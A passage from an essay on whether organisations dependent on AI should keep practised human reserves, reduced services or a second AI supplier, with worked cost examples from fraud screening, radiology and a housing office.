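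This might work for auditors or software developers, whose clients can often prove that a mistake occurred. It would do less for people refused a benefit, who rarely know why and cannot choose another office. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, which might benefit from a market for such inspections. The models illustrate the idea but do not test it. Since January 2026, some insurers have begun to avoid the risk altogether by excluding generative AI from general liability policies.

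### Whether a reserve is worth its cost

A reserve is worth keeping if its yearly cost is less than the chance of needing it that year multiplied by the loss it would avoid. For example, a hypothetical payments company has ten fraud analysts who each cost 80,000 a year. They spend one day in five screening payments without AI, which costs 160,000 a year, and tests cost another 20,000, so the reserve costs 180,000 a year in total.

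The company estimates a 5 percent chance each year of having to work without its AI for a month. Without practised analysts, it would lose 6 million to fraud and delays in that month. With them it would still lose 2 million, because ten people can screen only the largest payments. Keeping the analysts in reserve therefore avoids a loss of 4 million, which at a 5 percent chance is worth 200,000 a year on average. This makes the reserve just worth keeping, though it would not be if the chance were below 4.5 percent.

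The company is unlikely to know the chance this precisely. Ten years without an interruption would be unsurprising whether the chance was 4 or 6 percent. Gan and Gan see an advantage in a minimum standard, because an organisation can meet it without estimating how often the AI will fail. Whoever sets the standard still has to judge whether the protection justifies the expense.

The result also depends on who bears the loss. If customers bear 70 percent of it, the reserve saves the company only 1.2 million in a bad month, or 60,000 a year on average, and the company will drop it. Gan and Gan find a similar effect in their simulation with the middle checker. An organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors when the checker fails, compared with 50 percent for one that bears all of it. In such cases it makes sense for a regulator to require the reserve, or for the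 law to make the company pay its customers' losses.

### When the AI is better than any person

All of this assumes that a practised person would do the job tolerably well, which is no longer true of some work, or soon won't be. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, accepts that full automation may suit low-risk or time-critical tasks, and notes that stress, information overload and bias impair human decisions in a crisis. Putting a person in charge could therefore be more dangerous than leaving an AI running when its reliability is in doubt. *Position* also warns of supersession, in which AI develops abilities beyond those of any human expert. Practice could not prepare people to take over work that requires those abilities.

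Having people practise a task can harm others if they do it worse than the AI. Suppose an AI misreads 1 scan in 100 and radiologists misread 5. A hospital that has radiologists read 2,000 of its 10,000 scans unaided would get about 80 extra misreadings a year. It can avoid most of that harm if the AI also reads those scans before anyone acts on the result and another doctor reviews any disagreements, though this takes extra time. Someone who practises driving in traffic can't have each decision checked this way before it takes effect.

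People who can judge an AI's work but can't do it themselves know when to stop the AI, but somebody else then has to provide the service. Judging is often much easier than doing. A person who could never devise a timetable for a thousand trains can still see when a timetable puts two of them on the same track at the same time. But Bainbridge doubted that people could check a machine that was installed because it outperformed them, and the experiment with programmers suggests that people learn to find faults partly by doing the work. Reviewers may also need far more skill than they have. In Gan and Gan's example, to catch 99 percent of errors without the checker, reviewers would need more than six times the skill of the team that catches half. An organisation could at least test whether its reviewers are good enough by planting errors for them to find.

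A reduced service is often a better answer, because people then need to do only the most urgent work, or can work more cautiously. If Gan and Gan's reviewers may hold back 20 percent of sound work instead of 5, the skill they need to catch 90 percent of errors falls from 8.31 to 4.26. The director of the housing office renewed a faulty system because one caseworker could assess only 70 of 400 files. If no more than 70 of those applicants were about to lose their homes, the director could have cancelled the contract, had the caseworker assess them first, and given the others a provisional payment. This requires someone to decide beforehand who comes first and to have the legal power to make provisional payments. It doesn't work where every case is urgent, as in an intensive care unit.

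Where neither delay nor human work is safe, an organisation can keep a second AI supplier, with a rehearsed exit plan. This may also be cheaper for the payments company. Suppose four-fifths of its risk comes from the supplier failing and one-fifth from losing trust in AI screening altogether. A second supplier that costs 60,000 a year would avoid the 4 million loss if the first supplier failed, which is worth 160,000 a year. The analysts would then protect the company only against a 1 percent chance of losing trust in all AI screening, and would have to avoid a loss of more than 18 million to justify the 180,000 they cost.

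That calculation holds only if the two suppliers fail independently. Tomašev and colleagues warn that dependence on a few underlying models could make many systems fail together, and two suppliers may rent the same model or run on the same cloud. A company can check for this by giving both systems the same planted errors to find. If each misses 1 in 20 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error about 1 time in 400. If they have the same blind spots, both could miss as many as 1 in 20. When the systems disagree, someone has to decide which is right, so the company still needs a few people whose judgment has been tested.

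For work that can slow down, a reduced service run by people is the safer choice, because it still works if a problem affects every AI system. A second AI supplier may be the only realistic fallback for work that cannot slow down and that people do much worse than AI. The organisation could then move the task from one AI to another, but it could no longer do the task itself.
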